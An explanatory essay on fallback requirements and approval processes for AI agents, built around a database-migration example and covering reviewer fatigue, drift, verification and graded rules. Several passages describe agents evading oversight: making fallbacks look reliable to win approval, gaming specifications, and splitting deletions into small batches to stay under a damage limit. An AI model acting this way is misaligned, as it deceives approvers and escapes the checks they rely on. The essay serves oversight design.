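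Approvers also have limited time. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but people's ability to verify it has not kept pace. An approver who cannot follow every line of a migration script can still check that the old database is intact and that last night's rehearsal worked. *A list of core AI safety problems* applies the same reasoning to much larger plans. Dalrymple wants people to check the model and the specification, which should be far simpler than the plan, and formal methods to check the plan itself.

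The remaining argument for fallbacks is that people can learn from a reversible mistake and try again. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid AI progress will bring many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, which would leave little time to learn from one before the next. This is a good reason to preserve fallbacks, but an irreversible step can still be the right one. For example, deleting an old database that nobody uses may protect customers, because intruders could otherwise steal it.

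### Effects that have no clear safe set

It is harder for a program to test whether a message has misled someone than whether a database is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, and that people would still disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may work in ordinary use but fail when a capable system optimizes for it.

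They suggest handling unpredictable people by checking the specification against a whole set of possible behaviours, much as Pek and Althoff's planner allows for every legal movement of other drivers. This works less well for persuasion, where the concern is that the system could change what people want. When a commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* raised mass propaganda, Dalrymple replied that the planner's model should be largely agnostic about how people behave, and that the planner should be penalized for diverting the world from its expected course. The commenter asked how the penalty could block propaganda while allowing the side effects of useful work, which the discussion did not resolve.

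An approver can at least limit how many people a mistake affects. Suppose the agent has to email 200,000 customers about the new database. Nobody can unsend the emails, but the agent can send 200 and wait a day for complaints before it sends the rest, so that a bad link reaches far fewer people. The number of recipients is easy to check, but it doesn't measure harm, since a single email that reveals someone's medical history could be serious.

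### When pausing does harm

If the agent stops halfway through segment 3, it may leave neither database taking orders. A rule requiring an agent to pause whenever it is unsure could therefore cause the damage it was meant to prevent. The form avoids this mistake because its safe set requires one database to keep taking orders. An indefinite pause would not qualify as a fallback, so the script has to finish the switch or reverse it.

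However, approvers can protect only the people and systems they know about. A delivery company may read the old database every night even though nobody at the shop remembers the arrangement. The agent can check the access logs for such users before segment 3, but a tax program that runs once a year might not appear in them. If nobody can find out who depends on a system, the fallback should keep it running with reduced functions where possible.

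### Small steps that add up

Suppose an agent moves 1% of a company's customers to a new system each week, and the company can always reverse the latest move within an hour. After two years, all the customers have moved, the staff who ran the old system have left, and its supplier has closed. The company can no longer return to the old system, even though every segment of the plan had a fallback.

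Recursive feasibility allows a system to drift far from where it started, because the safe state at the end of each fallback can move. A car that can always stop within 40 m may still drive hundreds of kilometres from home. Drift can also happen when no single component is at fault. A comment on *The Open Agency Model* compares an open agency to a corporation of good people that still drifts towards bad outcomes.

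A second check on the whole plan can limit the drift. For example, after every ten segments the company could estimate how long returning to the original system would take, and require new approval if it would take more than a week. The company would also have to decide when to stop protecting the original system, since keeping it forever would defeat the purpose of the move.

Modelling errors also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even if a world model is very unlikely to be wrong at any one step, a safety proof that relies on it gives a weaker guarantee as the plan gets longer.

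### Evidence that comes from the planner

An agent that wants approval has a reason to make its fallback look reliable. Even an honest agent can repeat its own mistake. If it misreads a date field while copying and also writes the test that compares the two databases, the test may repeat the misreading and pass. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about planners that share an error with the model they use, and recommends a separate layer of protection.

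ARIA would let an untrusted AI search for a proof and have a small, trusted program check it. ARIA argues that such a checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases, because the proof has to cover every case. But the proof covers only what the specification includes. If the specification omits the notes field, an agent can prove the migration correct and still lose the notes. A commenter on davidad's draft warned that a planner strong enough to find the desired policy would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem it has to prove. Ammann likewise expects that people will have to audit the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

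In the database example, someone other than the agent should choose and run the test. If a random sample of 3,000 records contains no errors, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of all records are wrong. That could still be 2,000 customers, so a full comparison is worth the computing time. The agent also should not know in advance which records a reviewer will check by hand.

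### Approvers who relax

People may check less carefully when they know a fallback exists. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them.

Suppose approvers catch 80% of bad segments when there is no fallback, so the other 20% do damage. With a fallback that works 90% of the time, they relax and catch only 40%. The fallback fails on a tenth of the 60% they miss, so 6% of all bad segments do damage. The fallback is still worth having, and would make things worse only if it failed more than a third of the time.

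Approvers may carry the habit over to segments that have no fallback. If they also catch only 40% of the faulty ones, the share that do damage rises from 20% to 60%. An approver who has just accepted three reversible database segments should therefore not receive an irreversible fourth in the same format, with the same button.

### Universal and graded rules

A universal rule would require every segment to have a fallback before it begins. The rule is simple, and an agent cannot avoid it by describing a segment as harmless. But it would prevent the company from ever deleting the old database, even if the law required it to, and the agent from ever sending an email. People would soon make informal exceptions or accept fallbacks such as "send an apology".

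A rule graded by severity requires a fallback only if the possible damage exceeds some limit. This saves effort on trivial work, but it relies on a forecast of the damage, which can be wrong. The command that deleted Grigorev's course database looked like routine cleanup. The limit also has to apply to the running total of damage. Otherwise, an agent could delete a million records in a thousand small batches, each below the limit.

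Reversibility is easier to judge in advance, although it can change while a plan runs. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would cost too much. It also gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools the task uses and is known before the task starts. The ratio is less useful for approval, because a single irreversible step can matter more than all the reversible ones. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) accompanies a specification and a registry of reversibility classes for agent actions. A shared registry could spare each company from classifying common tools itself. However, a grade based only on reversibility would treat sending a thank-you email as strictly as deleting a database.

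Another option is to require a fallback by default and allow exceptions with separate approval. *Parallax* (2026) describes such a system, which saves the affected files or records before any destructive action within its own domain. The paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside that domain, such as sending emails. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval gates cost money and slow agents down, and that strict policies may block harmless actions.

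Having people review only the exceptions reduces that burden. Suppose an approver has six hours a day for 240 segments, or 90 seconds each. If a program can check the forms for the 228 segments with a tested fallback, the approver has half an hour for each of the other 12. The program should send any segment it cannot classify to the approver, since an irreversible step wrongly classified as having a fallback would get no human review.

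Whoever is responsible for the customer data should grant the exception for segment 4, because the migration's manager, like a pilot close to the runway, is under pressure to finish. The person requesting it should explain why the company cannot keep an archive instead and which errors would become permanent. The company should also count how many requests it refuses or sends back for changes. If it has approved all of the last 200, it should have someone else review a sample, because the approver may have stopped reading them.
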